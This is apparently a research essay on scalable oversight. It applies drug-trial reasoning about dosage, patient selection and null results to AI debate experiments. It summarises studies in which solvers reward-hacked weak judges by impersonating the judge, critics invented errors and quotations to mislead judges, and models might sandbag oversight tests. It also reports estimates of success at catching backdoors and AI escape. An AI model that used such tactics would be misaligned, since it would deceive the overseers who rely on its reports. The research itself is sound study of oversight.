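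The judge stayed the same throughout. On its own, it could solve about 67% of the problems, slightly more than the solver could at the start of training, but the solver soon overtook it.

The performance gap recovered comes from the three peak accuracies given earlier: 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with direct rewards for correct answers. With the unrounded figures, it is:

$$
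\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45
$$

The 45% represents only 2.1 points, and the estimate is imprecise. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 0.9987. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, the 95% interval for debate's advantage is about 0.7 to 3.5 points, or 16% to 75% of the gap, even if we treat the 77.3% as exact.

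The larger benefit appeared as training progressed. In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall, because it was learning to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. The solver declared problems flawed, used authoritative language and inserted comments posing as the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

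With a critic, the solver didn't develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because developers would use debate where they don't have the correct answers, so they couldn't see when accuracy had peaked, and the rising reward would give them a reason to keep training.

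The result depends heavily on when a team measures it. Debate took longer to reach its peak, so a team that stopped early could have found no benefit, or even a loss. A team would have found a modest gain by comparing the two peaks, and a much larger one by comparing the models after long training.

However, the two conditions differed in more than the critic. In debate, the researchers made the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, four times smaller to keep training stable, and they spent only half of each batch on improving solutions. Slower learning might have delayed the reward hacking, so some of debate's advantage late in training may not come from the critic's arguments.

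The researchers partly addressed this by matching solvers and critics with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training, and the solver after about 40%. Accuracy then held up for the remaining steps, which suggests that debate did more than postpone the decline. A baseline with the same smaller learning rate would be a more direct test.

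Training the critic also seems to have been essential. In preliminary experiments, critics that didn't learn alongside the solver gave results similar to the baseline or worse. If the researchers had tried only those critics, they would have had a null result for debate training. A fixed critic may have helped too little because it couldn't respond as the solver adapted to it.

### When a critique is too long

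Kenton and colleagues also found an upper limit. In early runs, the critics could write as much as they liked. Their critiques grew much longer, and the critics soon won on almost every problem, including those the solver had got right. The researchers attribute this to the judge's bias towards longer arguments. When the judge rejects nearly everything, the solver gets almost no more reward for a correct solution than for a wrong one.

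The researchers stopped this by limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing it for exceeding the limit. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. The solver's accuracy still remained stable. The researchers think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restricts it.

A word limit therefore works like the top of a therapeutic window. But the researchers acknowledge that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. In the invented physics experiment, a 50-word limit looked like an obvious underdose, but it might be a sensible precaution for a critic under strong pressure to win. So the best length may depend on how the critic was trained, and a team can't simply copy it from another experiment.

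The limits don't always prevent the problem. Kenton and colleagues describe a training experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) that also used mathematics and a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse over training.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that Wells and colleagues got a less favourable result because they used easier problems. Their model could already solve most of the problems before training, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by limiting its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). This is one team's explanation of another team's result, though, and the two experiments also used different models. No comparison has yet changed only the difficulty of the problems.

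The judge's strength may also matter. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Their critic then behaved much like Wells and colleagues' critic, inventing quotations, falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and easily swaying the judge. A dose that a strong judge can tolerate may be too high for a weak one, just as a dose that is safe for an adult may harm a child.

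### Do more rounds help?

When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates, the judges' scores didn't measurably change. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first response. Parrish and colleagues' judges had gained nothing from rebuttals either.

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges already scored within 3 points of the critic after reading its critique. If a judge has absorbed nearly everything the critic knows, a second speech can add little, and the first critique would already be near the flat top of the dose-response curve. In the other two pairings, the judge gained almost nothing from the critic, and repeating an unhelpful argument probably wouldn't change that. Extra rounds could therefore fail for different reasons in different pairings.

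Kenton and colleagues tested an extra round during training, in which the solver replied to the critic before the judge decided. In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, the extra round had no advantage. With the weakened judge, verdicts held up best with a critique and a reply, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and the extra round produced nearly the same solver accuracy as training with the standard judge without it.

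These findings are compatible. An extra round seems to help when the judge is weak enough to need it and the debaters are learning from its decisions. Elasky and colleagues tested only finished models and say their study doesn't cover the value of rebuttals in training. Both sides in their debates also spoke at the same time in each round, whereas the solver in the training experiment had read the critique before replying.

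It isn't clear why the extra round helped. Supporters of debate would want careful corrections, but the solver's replies used capital letters, bold text and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge paid more attention to mathematical details than when it saw only a critique. The threat of a reply may have made some bluffs less effective, or the reply may have cancelled out the critique's emotional pull. A team could test this by substituting an equally emphatic reply that contains no mathematics.

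### A stronger debater is a different agent

The comparison with dose is weakest when the dose is a debater's skill. A 600 mg dose contains four times as much of the same molecule as a 150 mg dose, but replacing GPT-4 with a skilled human, or an untrained critic with a trained one, doesn't add more of the same thing. These debaters have no common unit of dose, and there is no good reason to expect a smooth curve between them. A team can vary word limits or the number of rounds while keeping the debater fixed, but replacing the debater is closer to testing a new drug.

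Training can even override a debater's instructions. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to act as honest brokers, confirming correct solutions and objecting only to serious flaws. They told others to present the strongest case against the solution. After training, both kinds of critic were adversarial and nitpicking because the reward favoured it, so their instructions were a poor guide to what the judge received.

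The reward could also improve behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but it learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about its usual level. But when the researchers told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training because the judge kept accepting them. The solver's accuracy still improved, but the judge's verdicts were worse. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that is only following a prompt.

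Another difference from a drug is that a capable model might recognise a test of oversight and deliberately write weak critiques. The null result would then look like an underdose, and researchers would naturally respond by using a stronger critic. But a stronger critic might be better at hiding that it is holding back, which could make the real problem harder to find.

A team could look for this by measuring what the critic can do when its reward no longer depends on persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train their critic just to label solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. This helps explain why the critic learned slowly when it had to convince the judge of the truth. It could learn to recognise errors, so the main obstacle was probably convincing the judge that they were errors. If a critic labels solutions well after this training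 but offers weak objections in debate, the team should investigate the critic's incentives before adding rounds or words. The method requires problems with known answers and assumes that the model doesn't also resist this training.

For the quantities that behave more like a dose, a team can run a dose-ranging trial. It might give one judge critiques of 0, 50, 150 and 500 words from the same critic. If the judge is right about 75% of the time, the team would need about 1,200 judgements at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference between two lengths. Bionomics had to divide its patients among the doses, but an AI judge can assess the same problems at every length, which should reduce the number of judgements needed. If critiques of 50 and 150 words both do no better than none, and 500 words makes the judge worse, the team has good evidence that no length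 in that range will make this critic useful to this judge.

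## Whether the right judges and questions were chosen

A drug can reach its target at a good dose and still do nothing for a patient whose illness doesn't depend on that target. If a trial enrols many such patients, the average result may hide a large benefit to the others. Oversight experiments have the same problem when the judges can't follow the help, or when no help could change their verdicts on the questions chosen.

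### Choosing patients who can respond

Drug developers guard against this with enrichment. FDA's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials* (2019) defines it as using a patient characteristic, chosen in advance, to select people in whom a trial is more likely to detect an effect if the drug has one. Developers can do this in several ways:

- They can reduce random variation, for example by excluding people whose symptoms fluctuate widely.
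- They can pick patients who are likely to get worse (prognostic enrichment). A trial can't show that a drug prevents asthma attacks in people who rarely have them.
- They can pick patients who are likely to respond to the drug, often because a test shows that its target matters in their disease (predictive enrichment).

Unresponsive patients are expensive because the number of patients a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect. Suppose a share $p$ of patients have a marker that predicts response, and the drug helps the others only a fraction $r$ as much. Compared with a trial of marker-positive patients alone, a trial of everyone needs this many times more patients:

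$$
\text{sample size ratio} = \frac{1}{\left(p + r(1-p)\right)^2}
$$

If a quarter of patients have the marker and the drug does nothing for the rest, a trial open to everyone needs 16 times as many patients as one limited to those with the marker. If the rest get half the benefit, it needs 2.6 times as many. The formula reproduces the figures in the FDA guidance. The practical advantage of the limited trial is smaller than these ratios suggest, because the developer has to test about four patients to find each one with the marker.

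The same arithmetic applies to questions. In the invented physics experiment, the unaided judge was right on 70% of 200 problems. Suppose it gets 90% of the 100 easier problems right and guesses on the other 100. Critiques raise its accuracy from 50% to 82% on 50 of the harder problems and make no difference on the other 150 problems. Over all 200, the team would detect the resulting 8-point gain only about 45% of the time. If it tested only the 50 problems where critiques help, it would detect the 32-point gain about 93% of the time.

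To find those problems, the team could borrow a design from drug trials. Developers give every patient the drug, keep the patients who improve, take them off it, and then randomly assign them to the drug or a placebo. This works only if the drug's effect wears off. The design suits AI judges well because a fresh copy of the model retains nothing from the first round.

Selection has to come before the trial, though. The guidance rejects dropping patients who turn out not to have taken their pills, because even people who reliably take a placebo have different outcomes from people who don't. The Physicians' Health Study instead gave its volunteers an 18-week trial run and left out about a third of them for poor adherence before assigning treatments. Similarly, an oversight team can screen judges with a practice debate, but it shouldn't remove the ones who ignored the real debate.

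### Antibodies against interleukin-5

Eosinophils are white blood cells that can damage the lining of the airways. Interleukin-5 is a signalling protein that helps them mature and move into the lungs, so an antibody that blocks it should relieve asthma.

In 2000, Leckie and colleagues gave 24 non-smoking men with mild allergic asthma a single dose of an antibody against interleukin 5 or a placebo. According to *Anti-Interleukin 5 (IL-5) and IL-5Ra Biological Drugs*, the antibody lowered the number of eosinophils in the blood for up to four weeks, but early studies of this kind found little effect on how the airways reacted to an inhaled allergen. In another study, 24 patients received three doses of the antibody mepolizumab or a placebo, and there was again no clear benefit.

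Critics objected to the size and methods of the early studies, but a trial of more than 300 patients with moderate to severe asthma also failed. *Severe asthma*, a review of antibody treatments, reports that people saw this result as the "final nail in the coffin" for the approach.

The trials had good evidence that the drug was active. It had reached the bloodstream and sharply reduced eosinophils, the cells it targeted, although the evidence from the airways was weaker because some eosinophils remained there. A reviewer applying Pfizer's three pillars might well have concluded that the idea had failed. But the researchers hadn't checked whether eosinophils were driving these patients' asthma.

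Researchers later selected patients who had eosinophils in their airways. *Biologic Medications for Severe Asthma* reports that mepolizumab then reduced exacerbations, or serious flare-ups, and let patients who depended on steroid tablets lower their dose. Larger trials, including DREAM in 2012, confirmed the benefit. Exacerbations typically fell by 40% to 50%, compared with 10% in an earlier trial that didn't select patients this way. By the inverse-square rule, a trial needs roughly 20 times as many patients to detect a 10% reduction as a 45% one.

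The studies differed in their outcomes as well as their patients. The first studies mostly measured lung function and reactions to allergens, while the later trials counted exacerbations in people who had them often. Selected patients might have shown no benefit on the original measures either, so the lesson is partly about choosing an outcome that the drug can change. Still, selecting patients proved practical, because researchers found that a simple blood count could replace the sputum test.

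### A subgroup that didn't hold up

The same strategy worked less well for lebrikizumab, an antibody against interleukin-13, another signalling protein involved in asthma. Airway cells respond to interleukin-13 by making the protein periostin, so patients with high periostin seemed most likely to benefit. *The Possible Roles of IL-4/IL-13 in the Development of Eosinophil-Predominant Severe Asthma* reports that in phase II, exacerbations fell by 60% in these patients and by 5% in the others.

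The developer then followed statisticians' advice by naming the subgroup in advance and running two identical phase III trials, LAVOLTA I and LAVOLTA II, each with more than 1,000 patients. *Efficacy and safety of lebrikizumab in patients with uncontrolled asthma* (2016) reports the results. The main test was whether exacerbations fell in patients with high periostin or high eosinophils. In LAVOLTA I they fell by 51% at the lower dose and 30% at the higher one. *Monoclonal antibodies in the management of asthma* notes that LAVOLTA II missed its target. According to The Hospitalist, Nicola Hanania, who presented the results, said the discrepancies ruled out a definite conclusion about the drug's benefit.

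The drug could still work despite one success and one failure. If it did, and each trial had an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, exactly one of the two would succeed 32% of the time. But if the developer had run only LAVOLTA I, the benefit in the subgroup would have looked confirmed.

Later evidence is also divided. *A meta-analysis of anti-interleukin-13 monoclonal antibodies for uncontrolled asthma* pooled five trials of lebrikizumab and a similar antibody, tralokinumab, and found fewer exacerbations in patients with high periostin but no clear benefit in the rest. Pooling isn't a fresh test if the data include the trials that first suggested the subgroup. *The Intriguing Role of Interleukin 13 in the Pathophysiology of Asthma* reports that in tralokinumab's phase III trials, periostin did not predict which patients would respond. Corren (2024), in *Lebrikizumab in Uncontrolled Asthma*,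 reanalysed the LAVOLTA trials and found a benefit in a narrower group of patients, but that finding would need a new trial in that group.

Researchers tested plausible biological markers for both mepolizumab and lebrikizumab in new trials, but only the mepolizumab result kept recurring. A plausible explanation for a subgroup result is therefore a reason to test the result again, rather than to accept it without a test.

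### Patients with no room to improve

Zhu's observation that only 10 of 87 schizophrenia trials required a measured cognitive deficit comes from *The Use of Cognitive Screening in Pharmacotherapy Trials for Cognitive Impairment*, by Cotter, Barnett and Granger (2019). They searched a public register for placebo-controlled trials that used a cognitive test as a main outcome. None of the 87 balanced its treatment groups by degree of impairment, and only one planned to check whether any benefit was limited to impaired patients.

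About a quarter of people with schizophrenia score as well as healthy people on cognitive tests, and Cotter and colleagues cite evidence that these patients rarely improve in trials. If a quarter of the participants can't improve, a trial designed to have 80% power has about 56%. The problem may be worse for some abilities. In pooled data from 2,616 patients, about half scored within the normal range or higher on problem solving. If half can't improve, power falls to about 29%.

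That is a serious loss, but it doesn't fully explain the failures. Even at 29% power, drugs that worked would have succeeded in more than a quarter of their trials, yet by 2021 regulators had approved none, so some of the drugs probably didn't work. Cotter and colleagues also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since they worked for Cambridge Cognition, which sells cognitive tests.

Patients can also be too impaired to respond to a drug. Zhu argues that their brain circuits must keep some capacity to change, or "room to move". One proposed test is to give a single dose of another drug, memantine, and see whether the brain's response to sounds improves. The equivalent test for an AI judge would be to supply one clear, correct critique and see whether the judge can use it.

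Careless screening can create the appearance of a benefit. Someone who scores badly on one test may just have had a bad day and will tend to do better next time without treatment. *Randomised controlled cognition trials in remitted patients with mood disorders* therefore advises researchers to screen patients with a different test, or a parallel version, from the one that measures the outcome. The error could be large with AI judges. If a judge guesses on two-option questions and the team keeps only those it got wrong, a fresh copy that also guesses will get about half of them right, so accuracy will appear to rise from 0% to about 50% without any help. A comparison group that gets no help in the second round would reveal this.

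### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on how much the choice of judge matters. They wrote pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds, without any hidden text to quote from. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

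The study includes 507 human judgements from five experiments, but the main result comes from 92 people. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Another 80 people had assigned consultancy instead, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

| | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 38 | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 | 53 |
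| Consultancy (80 people) | 41 | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 | 39 |

Debate and consultancy corrected similar shares of the wrong answers, but people in consultancy abandoned 44% of their right answers, compared with 11% in debate. So the second debater seems to have helped mainly by stopping people from being talked out of right answers. Consultancy also raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate.

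The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. The 92 people started below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of the rise may reflect bad luck in their first answers. Two other groups also read debates and answered again before discussing the question with anyone. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points (95% interval about 5 to 16). The researchers also excluded people who failed an attention check after the session, which may have removed some of the judges who gained nothing from the debate.

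Model judges gave mixed results. The table shows the models tested without instructions to hold any particular belief. It omits two small open models whose scores also fell.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
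| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate's benefits may not extend to weaker AI supervisors. But most of the models weren't weak on these questions. They had probably been trained on the facts, so they resembled the schizophrenia patients with normal test scores. If 100% is the ceiling, GPT-5.2's gain of 5.5 points closed 37% of the gap between its starting score and the ceiling. The 92 people gained three times as many points but closed only 28% of their gap.

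A high starting score can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma did worse, though. The researchers suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not much weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters' level, and Gemma too far below it. But GPT-5.2 improved despite having almost the same unaided score as Claude Sonnet 4, so the gap in knowledge on these questions can't be the whole explanation. People, who were probably furthest behind the debaters, also benefited.

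To give the models more room to improve, the researchers instructed some of them to hold a false belief about the topic. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These judges may not be suitable test subjects. A model that knows the right answer but is instructed to believe the wrong one is like a trial participant pretending to be ill, and its response may depend on how closely it follows that instruction. The researchers also told the model to change its mind if the debate gave it good reasons, and they accept that it may have treated the two instructions as contradictory.

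A team can also choose a panel of judges rather than a single judge. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers in groups of three, majority accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it. Model panels didn't gain significantly from debate. When the models were allowed to discuss the debate, the accuracy of mixed panels of seven judges, drawn from a pool of five models, rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Discussion didn't help panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them brings little new information. But the mixed panels also had varied personas, so either the mix of models or the personas could explain their improvement.

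### A method that suits weak judges

The best protocol may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a cooperative alternative, in which two expert models that had given different answers looked for the point that caused their disagreement. In each round, either model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. In debate, each had to defend its original answer throughout. A weaker model then read the discussion and answered the question.

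Judges were right 62.1% of the time with the cooperative method and 49.2% with debate. For one pair of experts, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the cooperative method beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the stronger ones. A team that tested only strong judges would have rejected a method that seems to help weak ones.

These differences are fairly small for 367 questions. If each comparison used all of them, the margin of error could be as much as 7 points. But the researchers had predicted from their theory that weak judges would do better with the cooperative method, so the pattern wasn't just found by searching the data.

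The cooperative method may help weak judges mostly by leaving them less to decide, which would make the result less encouraging. The experts agreed on an answer in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. A judge's ability hardly matters if it nearly always accepts what the experts decide. Debate requires the judge to choose, so a stronger judge can do better.

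The choice of questions also favors the cooperative method. Jiang and colleagues used only questions that exactly one expert answered correctly. This is a sensible way to enrich a comparison, because the judge always has one right and one wrong answer to choose between. But it excludes questions on which both experts make the same mistake, where their agreement would mislead the judge. On the selected questions, the better expert in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average. A judge who always chose that expert would have done slightly better than the cooperative method, and one who tossed a coin would have matched debate.

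### Finding responders after the fact

A team with a null result can keep dividing its data until some group appears to benefit. If the protocol has no effect and the team tests ten independent groups at the usual 0.05 threshold, the team has a 40% chance of at least one false success. With 20 groups, the chance is 64%. Oversight experiments offer many ways to divide the data, such as by judge, debater, subject, difficulty or the judge's first answer.

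Some promising findings in this field concern responders of this kind, such as the three pairings that benefited in Elasky and colleagues' experiments and the questions in *Confirmation bias* that the AI got wrong. GPT-5.2 may be another example. Its result was still significant after Carro and colleagues corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but only barely.

Teams also often treat a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another as proof that the groups differ. In the pooled data from Carro and colleagues' human judges, people who began with a false belief about the general topic gained about 16 points from debate, while those who began with a true one gained between 5 and 6. We would expect this difference if the first group had more room to improve, but its 95% interval runs from about zero to 22 points, so it could still be due to chance.

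The remedy is to write down which group should benefit, and by how much, then rerun the experiment on new questions. To test everyone as well, the team can divide the permitted error rate between the two tests, for instance 0.04 for the named group and 0.01 for the whole sample. The new experiment should include some expected non-responders. The FDA encourages this in most trials where the marker is uncertain, because a trial of only marker-positive patients can't show whether the marker predicts who will respond.

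Repeating an experiment takes much less time and money with AI judges than with asthma patients. A team could test GPT-5.2 on 100 new pairs of statements in a day or so, and then on 100 more. Rerunning the original debates would be less useful, because any quirk of those questions that happened to favour GPT-5.2 would remain.

### Oversight can't be limited to responders

A drug can be valuable even if it helps only a minority of patients. About a quarter of breast cancers produce too much of a protein called HER2, which the drug trastuzumab targets. Trastuzumab extended survival by about five months in patients with advanced cancer of this type. The average benefit across all patients with advanced breast cancer would have been less than two months, and the drug can damage the heart, so regulators might not have approved it for everyone. Doctors test the tumour and give trastuzumab to the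 patients it is likely to help.

Oversight researchers have some of the same freedom. If debate works with one AI judge and not with another, a developer can use the first. But the developer can't restrict a model's work to questions the judge handles well, and people need oversight for the very work they can't check. Training makes this worse, because it can push a model towards whatever kind of wrong answer its judge tends to accept. Nothing comparable steers a disease towards the patients in whom a drug fails.

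A restricted protocol would also need an equivalent of the tumour test, a marker that identifies suitable cases without anyone knowing the right answer. The judge's confidence is one candidate. In part of Carro and colleagues' human data, judges were right after debate 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. But only 27.6% of judgements met that threshold, so the developer would need another method for the rest. The marker could also fail with a more persuasive AI, since consultancy raised people's confidence without making them more accurate.

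Future models are the hardest cases to select for. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the success of oversight changes as the gap in general ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They had many pairs of models play four games in which one model tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. They fitted lines relating each side's skill at the game to its general ability, as measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. On that scale, a gap of 400 points means people prefer the weaker model's answer about one time in eleven.

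| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding a hidden enemy among the players) | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's score is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge picking a side at random would be right 50% of the time. The estimates also assume the best available chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. The rates fall further as the gap in strength between the overseer and the model it checks widens.

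These figures are rough because Engels and colleagues assumed that every model lies on the fitted lines and that the steps in a chain are independent. As in most debate experiments, the adversaries were only following instructions. The pattern also varied with the questions. On one set of factual questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did hardly any better. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, neither side's ability made much difference.

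Even so, the estimates show why a responder found today may not remain one. A protocol that works for a particular judge and debater has been shown to work at only one gap in capability between them, and the next debater may be much stronger. A team could test for this by keeping the judge and questions fixed while using increasingly capable debaters. If the judge's gain shrinks with each step, the protocol may fail with the models that most need oversight.

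## When a null result counts against the idea

If a team has looked for faults in the dose, the patients and the trial and found none, the likeliest explanation left is that the idea was wrong. Developers have good grounds for this conclusion when:

- measurements show that the drug acted on its target
- the dose was high enough that more of the drug would probably not have helped
- the patients had room to improve, and the target could plausibly matter in their form of the disease
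- the trial had assay sensitivity and could have detected a useful benefit
- ideally, several different drugs with the same target also failed.

The last condition matters because any single molecule may have its own defect, such as an unnoticed side effect that cancels its benefit.

### A painkiller that blocked its target

The body makes a cannabis-like molecule called anandamide, and an enzyme called FAAH breaks it down. A drug that blocks FAAH should therefore leave more anandamide and relieve pain, as such drugs do in animals. Pfizer tested this idea with the FAAH blocker PF-04457845 in people with knee osteoarthritis.

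In the trial described in Pfizer's *Clinical Trial Results* (2015), each of the 74 patients took placebo for two weeks and an active drug for another two, in random order, with a break in between. The active drug was PF-04457845 for some patients and naproxen, a common anti-inflammatory painkiller, for the rest. The trial was "flare-enriched", which usually means that it selected people whose pain gets worse when they stop their normal painkillers, so they have room to improve.

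| Drug | Pain compared with placebo (0–20 scale) | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PF-04457845 | 0.04 points worse | 0.63 better to 0.71 worse |
| Naproxen | 1.13 points better | 0.47 to 1.79 better |

PF-04457845 cut FAAH activity by more than 96% and substantially raised the levels of four substances that the enzyme breaks down, so it acted on its target. Naproxen relieved pain, so the trial could detect an effective painkiller.

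An 80% interval is narrower than the usual 95% one, which for PF-04457845 would run from about 1 point better than placebo to 1 point worse. Pfizer had taken 1.8 points as the benefit of standard treatment. The trial makes a benefit that large very unlikely for PF-04457845, but it doesn't exclude a small one. It also doesn't establish that the drug is worse than naproxen, because with so few patients the 1.17-point difference between their results could be due to chance (p of about 0.11).

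Some researchers still defend the idea. McDougall, Muley and colleagues (2017), in *Early blockade of joint inflammation with a fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibitor*, point out that the pain of patients in Pfizer's trial may have had different causes, and that the drug acted on the whole body instead of just the knee. They injected the knees of mice with a chemical that causes arthritis and treated the area with another FAAH inhibitor from that day until three days later. Two weeks after the injection, the treated mice didn't have the heightened sensitivity to touch that untreated mice had developed.

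But people usually see a doctor about osteoarthritis long after it has begun. Even if the mouse result holds in humans, it supports early prevention, whereas Pfizer tested the drug as a treatment for existing pain.

Other FAAH inhibitors have also failed to relieve pain. *The endocannabinoid system as a putative target* reports that ASP8477 did not relieve pain from damaged nerves and ASP3652 did not relieve bladder pain. Because these trials involved other kinds of pain, they support the conclusion about osteoarthritis only indirectly.

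### Three drugs against CCR5

Three different drugs that target CCR5 failed in rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. CCR5 is a receptor that helps guide immune cells into inflamed tissue. *Maraviroc, a chemokine receptor-5 antagonist, fails to demonstrate efficacy* (Fleishaker, Garcia Meijide and colleagues, 2012) gives several reasons for having expected a CCR5 blocker to help. Patients' joint fluid contains high levels of the molecules that activate CCR5. Blocking the receptor reduced a marker of inflammation in arthritic monkeys. In some studies, though not all, a mutation that reduces CCR5 seemed to protect people from the disease.

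Fleishaker and colleagues tested maraviroc, and AstraZeneca tested AZD5672. Gomez-Reino, Regine and colleagues (2010), in *CCR5 blockade in rheumatoid arthritis*, tested SCH351125.

| Drug | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maraviroc | 110 | 28.4% responded, against 21.4% on placebo (not significant) |
| AZD5672, four doses | 371 | No dose did significantly better than placebo |
| SCH351125 | 32 | No improvement in symptoms, joint tissue or scans |

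None of these trials would be enough by itself. Maraviroc's dose occupies more than 90% of CCR5 receptors, but that figure comes from other studies, in healthy volunteers and people with HIV. The maraviroc trial didn't include a drug known to work for comparison, and its 90% interval ran from 6 percentage points worse than placebo to 22 points better. The SCH351125 trial gave only 20 patients the drug and measured its effects on joint tissue after 28 days.

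The AZD5672 trial fills most of these gaps. It tested a wide range of doses, and it included etanercept, an established arthritis drug, which did significantly better than placebo. (Patients knew when they were getting etanercept, which may have exaggerated its benefit.)

All three drugs failed, so a defect in one molecule is unlikely to be the cause, but the trials may have shared a fault. Patients in the maraviroc trial had been ill for nearly eight years on average, and Fleishaker and colleagues suggest that this may be too late for blocking CCR5 to help. If the other trials enrolled similar patients, all three could have missed a benefit for the same reason.

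With the figures from Pfizer's review again, three null results would lower a belief of 0.50 to 0.14 if the trials' faults were unrelated. If the trials were either all adequate or all inadequate, it would fall only to 0.30, hardly lower than the 0.35 after a single null result. Similarly, a team may learn little more from three failed debate experiments that share a question set and model family than from one.

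A laboratory experiment in *Why CCR2 and CCR5 Blockade Failed* (Lebre, Vergunst and colleagues, 2011) helped to explain the CCR5 failures. It tested immune cells called monocytes, taken from patients' blood. Blocking CCR5 stopped the cells from moving towards a single molecule that activates the receptor, but not towards fluid from arthritic joints, which contains many such signals. So a drug could block CCR5 completely without keeping these cells out of the joint.

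Blocking a related receptor, CCR1, did reduce the movement of cells towards joint fluid, even though CCR1 drugs had also disappointed in trials. One of these drugs had shown promise when taken every eight hours, then failed in a reformulated twice-daily version that produced lower drug levels. Lebre and colleagues therefore suggest that CCR1 may be a good target that needs very thorough blocking. Because they used cells from only a few patients and ran the experiment after the trials had failed, their result supports retesting CCR1 more strongly than it supports the claim that CCR1 is a good target.

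### How far the verdict reaches

These trials count against CCR5 as a target in rheumatoid arthritis, but not in other diseases. HIV uses the same receptor to enter cells, and regulators have approved maraviroc to treat HIV. The trials also don't rule out other drugs that interfere with immune cell movement. *Chemokines and chemokine receptors as promising targets in rheumatoid arthritis* describes an antibody against the signalling molecule CXCL10. After 12 weeks, 54% of patients taking the antibody with a standard drug had responded, compared with 17% of those taking the standard drug with placebo.

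Developers sometimes draw too broad a conclusion from a drug's failure. *Drug repurposing* (Krishnamurthy, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2022), a review of why companies abandon promising drugs, describes a "class effect", in which one drug's failure makes companies doubt others of the same kind.

Possible uses in other conditions still need evidence, though. After PF-04457845 failed in osteoarthritis, researchers tried it in psychiatric conditions. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* (Couttas, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) reports no benefit in post-traumatic stress disorder and a modest one in cannabis use disorder. But in the paper's table of results from a 228-person trial in cannabis use disorder, self-reported use fell less on the drug (42%) than on placebo (47%). A urine marker of use did fall further on the drug, by 46% compared with 29%.

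In oversight research too, if debate failed in a well-run experiment on law questions with human judges, the result would count against debate in that setting. A team would need a separate reason to conclude that debate also fails on code or with AI judges.

### Opposing arguments that changed judgement but not accuracy

The closest oversight case is *Confirmation bias*, which reports two experiments with human judges and no overall benefit in either. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, and answered again. Half of them also read the model's argument for each option before questioning it. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three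 of each person's four correctly. They told everyone that the model was usually but not always right.

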